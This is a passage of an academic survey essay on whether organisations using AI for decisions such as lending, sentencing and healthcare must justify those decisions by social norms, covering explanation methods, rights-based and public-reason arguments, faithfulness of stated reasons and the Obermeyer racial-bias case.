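# Requiring AI systems to justify their decisions to users by social norms and values

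## Explaining a decision and justifying it

Banks, employers, universities and public agencies use AI systems to score, rank and sort people, and chatbots grant or decline users' requests. Many philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists hold that the organisations behind these systems should tell the people affected how a decision was computed and show them that it was right by standards the surrounding society recognises. An *explanation* describes how a decision came about, and a *justification* gives reasons why it is right, by reference to norms, values or legitimate aims. A *norm* here is a standard of conduct that a society or institution holds people to, whether a law, a custom or a moral rule.

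A refused loan illustrates the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of an applicant who earns 900 euros a month, has a stable job and has recently defaulted twice. A model trained on the records of past borrowers estimates the probability that an applicant will fail to repay, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimate exceeds a set threshold. This applicant's estimate is 0.8, so the bank refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why.

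The bank could reply that the two defaults and the low income raised the estimate, or that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of at least 1,200 euros and no default in the past year. It could also reply that its credit policy exists to keep people from taking on debts they cannot afford, that it sets the income threshold from statistical models and regulatory guidelines, and that it offers applicants near the threshold another product or a new review. Tajouri and colleagues count only the reply about credit policy as a justification, because it offers reasons that "a reasonable person could accept, even if they disagree with the outcome". Even if the replies about defaults and income are true and complete, the applicant can still ask who chose the threshold and why they set it at that level.

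The advice about income is also useful for *recourse*, which means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time. *Contestation* means challenging a decision as wrong in order to have it reviewed or reversed. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which aims at a future decision, from contestation, which aims at a past one. Telling someone to earn 300 euros more takes the bank's rule as given, so it does little to help an applicant who thinks the rule is unfair or whose file contains somebody else's defaults.

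Writers disagree about what makes a justification succeed. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) holds that a justification gives the reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. Muralidharan and Savulescu similarly ask for an understanding of why the decision is correct. Tajouri and colleagues, who draw on the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, instead require that the recipient be able to endorse the reasons after deliberation, and they do not require an appeal to an outside norm. A bank can measure applicants' acceptance in a survey, but it can also manufacture that acceptance with a well-written letter, and whether a decision is correct does not depend on whether the applicant accepts it. Engineers sometimes use the word more loosely. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) classes any explanation aimed at a specific decision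 as a "justification", so "your defaults raised your score" would qualify.

### One decision and the policy behind it

The bank's statement about its credit policy is an *overall justification*, which defends the aims, criteria and trade-offs that the system applies to everyone. An *individual justification* defends one decision about one person. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) calls these two kinds "global" and "local".

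A generalisation can be sound without justifying a decision about a particular person. In one dialogue that Tajouri and colleagues construct, the applicant answers that the defaults came from a short illness and that every debt since then has been paid on time. The generalisation that people with several recent defaults tend to default again may hold for borrowers as a group but fit this borrower badly, and the bank agrees to reconsider. In another dialogue, the applicant's debts exceed the bank's limit of 45% of income, but a new permanent job has improved the outlook. The bank still refuses because it must apply the same standard to all applicants. Equal treatment is then the reason for disregarding the applicant's particular circumstances, and the decision is only as well justified as the 45% limit.

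Huang and Grote place justification wholly at the level of the model and everyone subject to it. The epistemic part concerns whether the model is reliable, which depends on a track record that experts have to establish and no single decision can reveal. The moral part covers fairness, legitimacy and the well-being of the people concerned. They also observe that the burden of proof shifts with the purpose. Developers and decision-making authorities must show that a model is reliable, while a person who contests a decision must find the error in it. They attribute to Dishaw the opposing view that a justification has to convey the reasons for the particular decision.

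Dishaw's side has a strong point in cases like the illness. If a bank proves that its model is right about nine applicants in ten, it has given a good reason for using the model but has not explained to the tenth applicant why the refusal should stand. But a complaint that lenders should not consider postcodes at all is about the policy, and details about one applicant's file will not settle it.

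### Who owes a justification to whom

In the loan case, the user is the loan officer who reads the score. The applicant is the *decision subject*, the person the decision is about, and may never see the system. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support decisions. A separate company, the developer, may have built the model. The public also has a stake, since lending rules affect who can buy a home or start a business. When a chatbot declines a request, the user and the decision subject are usually the same person. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, starts from an earlier list of six roles but finds it too short because it omits the ethicists, policy-makers and social scientists who also assess such systems.

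Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, define one party as accountable to another for some conduct if it must justify that conduct to the other and may face a sanction if the other finds the justification inadequate. Under this definition, the bank can owe the applicant a justification of the refusal and owe a financial regulator a justification of the whole scoring policy. The developer can owe the bank evidence that the model is fit for lending.

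Gillis and Simons want institutions to justify their decisions mainly to other institutions. They argue that individuals struggle even with simple disclosures, and must then relate the information to their own circumstances before they can act on it. They imagine a Facebook tool that lets people change their stated gender, race or location and see how their News Feed changes. Users might well feel that the company had explained itself, yet they would not have learned why it ranks posts by engagement. Kolářová and Schmude agree that governing institutions should provide oversight, but they would also give justifications to decision subjects, so that people can compare an institution's stated principles with their own treatment and trigger a review when the two do not match. That seems the better arrangement for lending, because a regulator can see patterns across thousands of refusals that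 no applicant can see, but may not know about an applicant's personal circumstances, such as an illness.

An AI system can display a justification, but the organisation using it is the one that owes it in Gillis and Simons's sense, because nobody can fine a credit model or vote it out. Decision subjects seem to see it this way too. Kolářová and Schmude cite research in which people treat such systems as "hand puppets" of the social agents in the background. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, compares a bank that buys a credit score to a judge who hears an expert witness. The judge may follow the expert in nearly every case, but cannot write a judgment that merely records the expert's conclusion. The EU's AI Act likewise places its duty of explanation on the deployer.

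Górski also points out a weakness in this arrangement. When several firms build and run a system together, each may not know what the others did, sometimes because of trade secrecy, so the bank that must justify the decision may lack the facts to do so. This is a reason to ask for "institutional" explanation, which *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists as a separate function of explanation and which names the person who approved the judgment and the person who supervises it.

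### Three technical kinds of explanation

Most tools computer scientists have built for opaque models are meant to explain how a decision came about. Three of them come up throughout the debate.

*Feature attribution* divides a model's output among its inputs. SHAP, a widely used method, expresses the output as f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ, where φ₀ is the model's average output and each other φ is one input's contribution. In the loan example, Tajouri and colleagues start from a baseline risk of 0.4, add 0.2 for the low income and 0.3 for the defaults, and subtract 0.1 for the stable job, which yields 0.8. SHAP calculates each contribution by revealing the inputs in every possible order and averaging the change in expected output when that input becomes known. The 0.3 for the defaults therefore measures a departure from the average case, not the risk that the model would assign to the same person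 with a clean record.

A *surrogate model* is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) builds a surrogate for a single case. It makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the original model on each, and fits a short formula to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs. For an applicant aged 30 with an income of 1,000 and two recent defaults, Tajouri and colleagues give the formula 0.7 × defaults − 0.3 × income + 0.2 × age, which makes sense if the inputs are on a common scale. Defaults have the largest weight, and a higher income lowers the score. The formula describes the surrogate's behaviour near this applicant and may fail for applicants who are very different. Age also counts against the applicant, and whether a lender may count age is a question about norms. Górski remarks that an applicant who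 learns of such a factor can use it as an argument in legal proceedings, so an explanation can supply evidence that a justification is missing.

A *counterfactual explanation* states how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. An algorithm typically searches for the altered application closest to the real one that falls on the other side of the threshold. The reply about 1,200 euros and no defaults has this form. Somebody has to define "close", for example by deciding whether 300 euros of income is a smaller change than one fewer default. Not every counterfactual helps the applicant. Górski gives the example of a person who would have got the credit at 50 or younger. For recourse, the search has to be limited to changes people can make, such as cancelling a credit card.

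All of these methods take the trained model as given. A lender with unlawful criteria could use them as well as a scrupulous lender could and get equally clear output. Kasirzadeh makes a related point with the example of a rejected job applicant, arguing that highlighting the inputs behind a prediction does not explain why anyone should trust that prediction.

### Where the demand comes from

People wanted more than a trace of the computation even before machine learning. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s reasoned with rules that programmers wrote with the help of specialists. Mycin, which advised physicians on infections, could answer "why?" by displaying the rule it was applying and the goal the rule served. A physician could follow the steps and still not know why the rule was a good one. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes the explanation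 facilities of that generation as largely attempts to put a program's internal goals and strategies into words.

William Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) addressed that gap. Swartout had worked on a program that advised physicians on doses of the heart drug digitalis, and saw that it could paraphrase its own instructions but not justify them, because the programmers had not put their medical reasoning into it. XPLAIN generated the advisory program from facts about the domain, such as the effect of high blood calcium on a heart under digitalis, and principles of treatment, such as lowering the dose when a patient has a condition that makes the drug more dangerous. It recorded the derivation, so it could cite the grounds for a rule as well as the rule. Those grounds were medical, and nobody disputed the aim of avoiding poisoning. In lending, an applicant may also want to dispute the bank's aims and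 how it trades them off. The computer scientist Ed Felten, whose list of problems Mueller and colleagues reproduce, describes that situation under the heading of injustice, where people may understand how an algorithm works but want to know how its workings are consistent with a legal or moral code.

Virginia Dignum brought social norms into the definition of accountability. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) quotes her definition, "the need to explain and justify one's decisions and actions" to users and others with whom the system interacts. *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) requires that accountability be derivable from the algorithms and data that produced the decision. The system must also represent the moral values and societal norms in force where it operates, and use them in deliberating. A chain of responsibility must link the decision to the user, owner, manufacturer,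 developer and anyone else who contributed. Research on "justified agency" pursues the same idea by designing systems to cite the norms they follow.

This is a demanding standard. A credit model trained on repayment records contains no representation of responsible lending, so the bank's statement about its policy would not meet it, even if the statement were sincere. By contrast, Tajouri and colleagues allow a justification to appeal to a norm that played no role in the system's design.

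The demand also conflicts with other things that people want from these systems. The reasons people will accept may differ from the true ones. In an example from Tajouri and colleagues, an employer rejects applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood and says that it hires locally to strengthen community ties. Openness conflicts with secrecy, and according to Górski, courts in Europe have let companies describe the main factors behind a score while keeping source code and exact parameters secret. Justifying a decision by shared norms depends on people sharing those norms. However, Dignum, citing the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, notes that cultures hold much the same values but rank them differently, so a self-driving car built on one ranking would protect its passenger and one built on another would protect the pedestrian.

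## Arguments for and against a duty to justify

Whether a bank, a court or a welfare office owes anyone a justification is a separate question from what a justification is. Some philosophers argue for such a duty on the grounds that people affected by a decision need reasons in order to deal with the institution. Others argue that the public must be able to check how institutions use power over its members. Most of these writers refer to a right or duty of "explanation", but they usually use that word to include the reasons why a decision was right, so their arguments are relevant to justification too.

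### What a person needs in order to deal with an institution

The political philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes the case for an individual right. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, works with a theory on which rights protect interests. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a right against decision-makers when a limit on the decision-makers' discretion is necessary to protect a weighty and widespread interest from a standing threat, and the limit comes at a tolerable cost.
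2. People living under hierarchical institutions that they did not choose have such an interest in "informed self-advocacy".
3. Opaque decision-making seriously threatens this interest.
4. To protect it, institutions have to explain both how their rules led to a decision and why those rules are appropriate.
5. Institutions can do this at a tolerable cost.
6. People therefore have a right to these explanations.

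Informed self-advocacy is the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt one's conduct to their rules, so it covers both contestation and recourse. It matters more when people cannot easily avoid the institution making the decision. A customer turned away from a restaurant can eat elsewhere, but few people can do without credit or a residence permit.

Stanford Rewired's *Here's How to Build Trust in Algorithms* uses the case of Eric Loomis to illustrate Vredenburgh's demand for reasons behind the criteria. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison after consulting an algorithm that rated him a high risk for reoffending. A descriptive explanation might be that Loomis's criminal record raised the score. Vredenburgh would also want to be told that a criminal record is a suitable indicator of future offending. If race had raised the score,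 nobody could defend the criterion that way, and the people running the system would have a reason to change it. Even the fuller explanation would justify only the prediction. A complete justification would also have to address whether a court should lengthen a sentence because of crimes a person might commit later.

The claim most open to doubt is that such explanations are necessary. To plan, an applicant may need to know only which changes would alter the result. To object, applicants need to know more, because they can't show that a criterion fails in their case without knowing its purpose. The applicant who defaulted during an illness has a good objection if the bank treats defaults as a sign of carelessness with money. If the bank treats them only as a statistical predictor, the applicant has to argue that people who default because of illness are more likely to repay than other defaulters.

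Publishing a system's goals, error rates and biases could partly justify its use without explaining the model's inner workings. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, accepts that this information lets people object to a system as a whole, but notes that it gives them little help in challenging a mistake in one decision. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, doubts that loan applicants can make much use of individual explanations either. An applicant who learns that a high ratio of debt to income counted against the application still cannot tell whether the ratio was high enough to justify a refusal. Robbins would therefore direct the explanation to the person using the algorithm. But this difficulty is also a reason to tell applicants more. If the bank explains why it sets its limit at 45% of income, the applicant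 or a debt adviser can check its reasoning.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject the right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of particular bureaucratic decisions. One can accept their conclusion and still value explanations. Under Vredenburgh's own theory, a right exists only if nothing less than a right would protect the interest at stake and the burden is bearable. A small decision that an official can easily reverse may meet neither condition.

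### Explanations that create dependence

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk worries that explanations meant to empower individuals can also give others power over them. Pamuk grants that a correct counterfactual explanation helps a person get the result they want. But the person has to take it on authority, since it reveals neither the reasons for the decision nor the reliability of the procedure. There are usually many ways to reverse a decision, and whoever chooses which one to mention influences how the person will live.

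Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child. The advice might be as simple as arriving on time for appointments, or as demanding as giving up alcohol, starting mental health treatment or moving house. Parents would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them. Human caseworkers also set conditions, but parents can argue with them. Pamuk adds that people who follow an algorithm's advice make its predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

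Publishing the details of a model makes people depend on experts instead of the state. Most people and many officials cannot interpret a list of parameters and weights, so governments hire specialists, often from the companies that built the tools. Officials were unusually open about the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores the risk to children reported to a Pennsylvania county. The county published much of its data and methods, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher watch its staff at work. Experts still disagreed about racial bias. The designers reported that the tool had reduced it, and an evaluation for the county found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the tool's predictions, whose effect was softened because staff distrusted the tool. According to Pamuk, county officials never publicly set out their goals and the trade-offs they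 had accepted, so the families most affected had little they could judge for themselves.

Pamuk's remedy is a "system-level justification", in which officials defend what the system optimises, how well its makers trained it to do so, and how it distributes benefits and burdens among different groups of people. The public would still need experts to measure the effects on each group, but people could dispute the officials' claims about the system's aims without a technical education. Pamuk's worry does not count against every individual explanation. Parents who hear the reasons for a decision, and not just a list of things to change, can dispute those reasons before deciding whether to comply.

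### Reasons that people with different values can accept

An organisation that has to defend its system in public needs to know which reasons will count. Reuben Binns, who works on the regulation of algorithms, bases his answer on *public reason*, an idea from the political philosophy of John Rawls and others. Under public reason, rules that bind everyone must be justifiable by principles that reasonable people can share, whatever their religion or personal morality.

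Binns considers a bank that has given its reasons to a rejected applicant who does not accept them. If the bank's standards settle the dispute, accountability becomes a formality. If the applicant's standards settle it, anyone with unusual views can block a system that is accurate and fair. Such disputes will keep arising because every scoring system embeds debatable assumptions about evidence and values. Binns concludes that, since neither side may simply impose its own standards, the bank must be able to justify its system in terms that all reasonable people could accept.

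This constrains both the organisation making a decision and the people affected by it. Suppose landlords have long turned away tenants of a certain religion, and a rental agency trains a scoring model on the landlords' past choices. The agency cannot defend the scores by saying that the model imitates the landlords well. If the agency then removes the bias, tenants of the favoured religion may find it harder to get a flat, but they have no valid complaint, because religion was never a good reason for preferring them. An organisation that can say only that a neural network produced a score has also failed to justify it. But Binns does not always require an account of the network's inner workings. With a search engine, it may matter more whether its makers optimise for popularity or novelty.

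Public reason leaves many questions open, and Binns does not commit himself to one version of the theory or to a fixed list of shared principles. People who agree on equal treatment can still disagree about what it requires. An insurer might charge women less because they drive more safely on average, although being a woman does not cause careful driving. Some people think only causes justify different treatment, while others accept accurate averages, and both views are reasonable. Shared principles also do not determine exact limits. Nearly everyone can accept that a lender should avoid bad loans without turning away people who would repay, but that does not settle whether the limit on debts should be 45% or 40% of income.

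Jocelyn Maclure derives a legal duty from the same idea. Maclure argues that when a decision affects someone's well-being, rights or opportunities, the reasons for it must be publicly available and compatible with a political conception of justice. Because people cannot assess reasons that no one can state, Maclure concludes that the law should oblige organisations that automate such decisions to show that they can explain and justify them. Maclure allows that organisations can do this through their own procedures as well as through an interpretable algorithm. Legislators might object that existing laws already embody public reason. Binns replies that no legislature can foresee every system, and that an organisation forced to spell out its goals and limits may discover a breach of the law in time to prevent it.

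### From power to publicity

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Seth Lazar (2022) starts from power rather than disagreement about values. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. AI can concentrate this power among a few people. Courts in many US jurisdictions, for example, use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The head of the company that makes it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

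Lazar argues that good ends are not normally enough to make the use of power permissible. The people who hold power must also use it in the right way, which he calls procedural legitimacy, and have the right to use it, which he calls proper authority. Procedural legitimacy requires them to stay within set limits, apply known rules consistently and answer challenges. Their authority comes from the people subject to the power, typically through democratic procedures.

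Lazar argues that neither legitimacy nor authority can exist in secret. He imagines a town that selects 1,000 litter constables at random by computer, notifies only the people selected and keeps no record. A passer-by whom a constable orders to pick up litter cannot tell whether the order comes from a real constable. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to grant them authority. Power therefore has to meet a *publicity requirement*: reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that those in power are acting legitimately and with authority. They can do so only if the powerful can explain their decisions and the computer systems behind them.

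The explanation needs to let citizens check what rules and data a system uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result, and who authorised whom to make the decision. Lazar gives the example of Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that sent thousands of people notices to repay benefits. A class action revealed that the scheme averaged people's incomes, which Lazar says it had no right to do.

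Lazar argues that showing each decision was right would not be enough. A benevolent dictator might have a good justification for every decree and still have no authority to issue it. A wrong decision has no sound justification, yet that may be when people most need an explanation. Publicity therefore requires an account of how the powerful actually decided, which raises the question of whether stated reasons must be faithful.

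Lazar's argument supports less in the loan case than it may seem to. He holds that the duty is owed mainly to the political community, and that elected representatives can receive explanations on its behalf when openness would let people game a system or would help a military enemy. A confidential inspection of the bank's model might then be enough, with no explanation given to the applicant. Lazar also distinguishes companies that govern on the public's behalf, such as platforms enforcing copyright law, from companies that merely operate with the public's permission. An ordinary lender is the second kind, to which he says standards of procedural legitimacy may not apply. Vredenburgh's argument helps here, because a borrower needs reasons whether the lender is public or private. Lazar regards the two arguments as complementary.

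### Whether people meet the same standard

John Zerilli and co-authors have asked whether critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. Nobody can inspect the neurons of a judge or a loan officer, and some of the reasons people give for their decisions are rationalisations. The argument is that if courts and employers accept a short statement of reasons from a person, they should accept a similarly simplified explanation from a machine.

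Maclure replies that this objection compares one brain with one neural network and leaves out the institutions in which people make decisions. Hearings, administrative reviews and similar procedures make up for some of an individual's errors and opacity. Lazar similarly argues that an official can say what procedure they followed, what evidence they used and whether they treated like cases alike, without any special insight into their own mind. Both replies meet the objection, but an organisation could defend its use of an opaque model in the same way, by documenting its procedures and evidence. The replies therefore support a duty on organisations more strongly than they support a ban on opaque models.

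Peters (2023) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that people who give a reason for a decision often regulate themselves afterwards so that their later thoughts and actions fit that reason. A loan officer who tells one applicant that two recent defaults were decisive has some motive to treat the next applicant with two defaults the same way. A SHAP chart of one refusal has no such effect on the model's next score. Peters warns that AI explanations may mislead people who expect the commitment that normally comes with a human reason.

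The strength of this reply depends on how often officials act on the reasons they give. The commitment can also come from the institution using the model rather than from the model itself. A bank, for example, can announce the reason for its policy, compare later decisions with that reason, and retrain the model when they diverge. The bank then regulates itself by its stated reasons, and it is also the party that owes the justification.

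### Which decisions call for reasons

Robbins agrees that some decisions require reasons, but thinks this depends on the possible harm rather than on the use of AI. A father will demand a reason if his daughter hits her brother, but not if she suddenly starts to dance. Robbins therefore argues that requiring all AI to be explicable would rule out useful tools that pose little risk, such as fraud detectors that lock a credit card until the customer confirms a payment, and a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The program is right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and recognises an arrest 30 seconds sooner on average.

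Robbins says the emergency-call program cannot cause harm, because a patient whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without it. In a footnote, however, he acknowledges the concern that operators might come to rely on the program and overlook an arrest they would otherwise have recognised. A tool's risk therefore depends partly on how people use it, which makes it harder to list in advance the decisions that an AI system need not justify.

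For decisions that do need reasons, Robbins argues that a person can check a model's reasons only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. Anyone who knows that, he says, could write them into a conventional program and would not need machine learning. But a lender may know that income and debt are acceptable grounds, and that height and race are not, without knowing how much weight to give income and debt. Machine learning can estimate those weights from repayment records. Robbins's argument is more convincing when a model finds a pattern that nobody had considered. If a diagnostic model relied on a particular eye colour, doctors would have to test the connection before they could cite it to justify a diagnosis.

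Michael Da Silva also draws on medicine to defend the use of AI that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribe lithium without knowing exactly how it works. They can justify the prescription by citing clinical trials, regulators' reviews and professional guidelines, and by obtaining the patient's consent. Da Silva argues against Maclure that public reason would also forbid accepted drugs if it required people to know how a tool reaches its outputs. If it requires only good reasons for allowing the tool, thorough testing can supply them even when the tool is opaque.

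Da Silva limits this defence to tools that pass rigorous tests, and makes it most firmly for lower-risk ones. He imagines a tool that consistently outperforms the average doctor on varied groups of patients, even though a SHAP analysis gives strange results about which inputs matter. He would keep using the tool and treat the strange results as a starting point for research. Maclure could accept much of this, since he already allows institutional answers. But Da Silva shows that people can justify using a system without explaining its computation.

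The argument is harder to extend to lending or sentencing. Lazar observes that researchers can test medical tools in randomised trials, and that doctors' interests largely match those of their patients, which gives patients grounds for trust. A bank usually cannot find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and it may profit from a policy that treats some of them badly. Without trials and shared interests, the people affected have a greater need for reasons they can examine themselves.

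### Accuracy and the final decision

A duty to explain could also lead to deaths. The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors who prefer an interpretable diagnostic tool to a more accurate one will leave some diseases undetected. It is uncertain how often doctors face that choice, since Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy. Buijsman's main reply is that an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions when a person makes the final decision.

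Buijsman describes an experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time. People who also saw the answers of an AI system that was 86% accurate were right 53.9% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. Professional recruiters instead relied too much on AI in a study by Dell'Acqua, in which 181 of them assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

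Neither result shows that explanations would have helped. Buijsman reports that showing people feature weights or counterfactuals helped little or not at all in most studies, although explanations designed to make an answer easier to check reduced over-reliance in a few. Someone who cares only about accuracy could even conclude from the hotel reviews that the human should be removed. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions, outcomes alone give no reason to reject it. In that case, the argument for keeping a person in charge has to rest on accountability and self-advocacy.

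In practice, he proposes keeping opaque AI at a distance from the final decision. One system for suspected sepsis suggests which tests to run, and doctors make the diagnosis from the results. A health insurer lets AI approve straightforward claims and passes the others to employees, who decide without its advice, so every refusal comes from a person who can give reasons. This division of labour is sensible, but it still needs an overall justification. If the AI sends one group's claims to staff more often than another's, that group will face more delays and refusals, and nobody will be able to see the pattern from a letter about a single claim.

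### Which norms should be the measure

An organisation can most easily justify its decisions by prevailing norms, such as statutes and settled customs. People can learn these norms in advance, and an auditor can check whether a system follows them. But following unjust norms does not make a decision right. Where landlords and their neighbours see nothing wrong in excluding a religious minority, a tenant-scoring system that does the same could truthfully cite local custom, but that custom would not justify the exclusion under public reason.

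Other norms are too vague to justify much. In March 2025, the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media posts for support of terrorist groups and revoking the visas of those it identified. According to news reports, the department revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. Many people would accept a rule against supporting terrorism, but it matters what counts as support. Pamuk would ask officials what definitions and examples they used to train the system, whether they covered all terrorist groups equally, and how many mistaken revocations they would accept to avoid missing one sympathiser. Until officials answer, citing the rule cannot show that a revocation was right.

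Norms may also be clear but disputed. After cancelling A-level exams because of the pandemic, the British government used an algorithm to assign grades based on each school's past results, students' rankings within their school and their earlier exam results. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Officials could state their aims openly: to limit grade inflation and keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years. The public still condemned the system for favouring private schools, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

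Pamuk uses this case against Lazar. The minister had authorised the algorithm, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate by race, sex or any other legally protected category, yet the public still considered it unfair. Lazar can reply that he also requires power to serve justified ends, but his argument does not include a way for citizens to settle a dispute about whether those ends are justified.

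Pamuk would leave that dispute to politics. She objects that when Binns appeals to what all reasonable people could accept, he puts the standard beyond political contest and treats citizens as passive recipients of justifications. On her view, officials may appeal to values that only their own supporters share, as long as they defend those values in public and face questions from legislators, the press and protesters. Lazar moves some way towards this position when he says putting reasons on the public record probably matters more than ensuring that nobody could reasonably reject them.

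Political contest can fail to protect foreign students, as the visa policy shows, because they cannot vote and a majority may be content with a system that treats them unfairly. Public reason can protect them by excluding some grounds for decisions, such as hostility to their religion, however popular those grounds are. But it does not determine where to set a grade boundary or how to weigh one kind of error against another. Those choices need political debate, which is possible only if officials disclose them first.

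## Whether the stated reasons must be the reasons that produced the decision

An organisation may disclose reasons that differ from the ones behind its decision. For example, a bank could refuse a loan because of the applicant's race but cite low income in its letter. If the letter gives a sound case for refusal, some philosophers would say it justifies the decision. Others also require *faithfulness*, the degree to which the stated reasons match what produced the decision.

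Both sides distinguish *motivating reasons*, which move someone to act, from *normative reasons*, which make the act right. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of John, who suspects he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it. His wish to know the result explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk. There can also be a good reason for an act that did not motivate it, as when a healthy person donates blood only to impress a colleague but still does some good.

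Babic and colleagues hold that normative reasons are what matter when people assess an AI system's decisions. They compare the assessor to an American appeals judge, who checks whether a trial judge's written reasons are sound, not whether that judge's past career as a prosecutor explains the ruling. In a footnote, they accept that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. This exception is large because a bribed judge can write a legally flawless opinion, so the objection has to be about what moved the judge.

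### A second model that argues for the result

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) imagine a system they call "Justifiable AI". An opaque model recommends a decision. A second model, trained on the subject matter and on moral philosophy, writes an argument that the recommendation is correct, and a person considers the argument before deciding. The argument is a *post-hoc rationalisation*, meaning that its reasons are composed after the recommendation and need not have played any part in producing it. Muralidharan and Savulescu accept that description and suggest that language models that write out a chain of reasoning arguably work this way already.

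They prefer this to explaining how the first model works because models mostly rely on proxies for the features that make a decision right. In their main example, Dave has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would probably spoil his enjoyment of food, and he sees little point in living without the meals he shares with his community. An AI system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnic group, which correlates with his preferences and his susceptibility to side effects. His physician, Susan, had favoured chemotherapy. If she learns only that ethnicity influenced the recommendation, she may reject good advice. She had entered Dave's background in the notes herself, but an argument about food would show her what she had overlooked.

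The example works well partly because Dave can check the argument. If the second model had wrongly assumed that he cared about food, he could tell Susan so.

Muralidharan and Savulescu then consider four aims that people usually cite in favour of transparency:

- **Fairness.** An explanation of one refusal cannot reveal a double standard. An auditor has to compare many decisions, and can do so by checking whether the justifications are consistent.
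- **Planning.** Applicants cannot change their race, but they can try to meet a reasonable standard for income and credit history. They also have to satisfy the banker, who makes the final decision, and not the model.
- **Contestation.** A decision deserves to be challenged when it falls short of the relevant standards, and a description of the computation does not show whether it does.
- **Trust.** Any defence of a mistaken recommendation is likely to contain a false premise or a bad inference, which an expert may notice. A doctor who has understood the argument can also take responsibility for the decision.

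All four arguments depend on the person in charge weighing the second model's argument and sometimes overruling the first model. If a banker approves every recommendation, applicants don't benefit from a reasonable published standard.

### Spending as a stand-in for medical need

Muralidharan and Savulescu also apply their view to a real algorithm. American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra appointments and dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for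 white patients.

The gap arose because the algorithm predicted spending, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, who have better access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

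Muralidharan and Savulescu point out that someone could know exactly how the algorithm predicts spending without knowing whether its selections are right. If the hospital ought to give places to the patients with the greatest need, the algorithm treats Black patients wrongly. If it ought to give them to those who would benefit most, spending could be a good proxy, provided that people who use less care also benefit less from it. That is doubtful, because patients who have had trouble getting care might gain the most from a programme that arranges it. Inspecting the algorithm cannot settle the matter. Obermeyer and colleagues note that a programme's effect on each individual is hard to estimate, so health systems simply assume that the neediest patients benefit most.

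The researchers could detect the disparity from scores and medical records alone, but they needed to know what the algorithm predicted to explain the disparity and propose a repair. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new prediction target that combined predicted costs with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

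A second model of the kind Muralidharan and Savulescu describe could have hidden the problem. It might have generated the argument that a Black patient just below the cut-off had made few outpatient visits and had low costs, and therefore needed less help than others. Those facts could all be true, but it would be a mistake to infer low need from low use of care, and a busy doctor might well accept the inference.

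### Reasons that the system relied on

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations should refer to the information that contributed to a recommendation, and "not to confabulations". The argument starts from moral responsibility. In the paper's example, Herbert, a personnel manager, rejects a Black applicant called April on the advice of an accredited hiring system, without knowing that the system marked her down for her race and gender.

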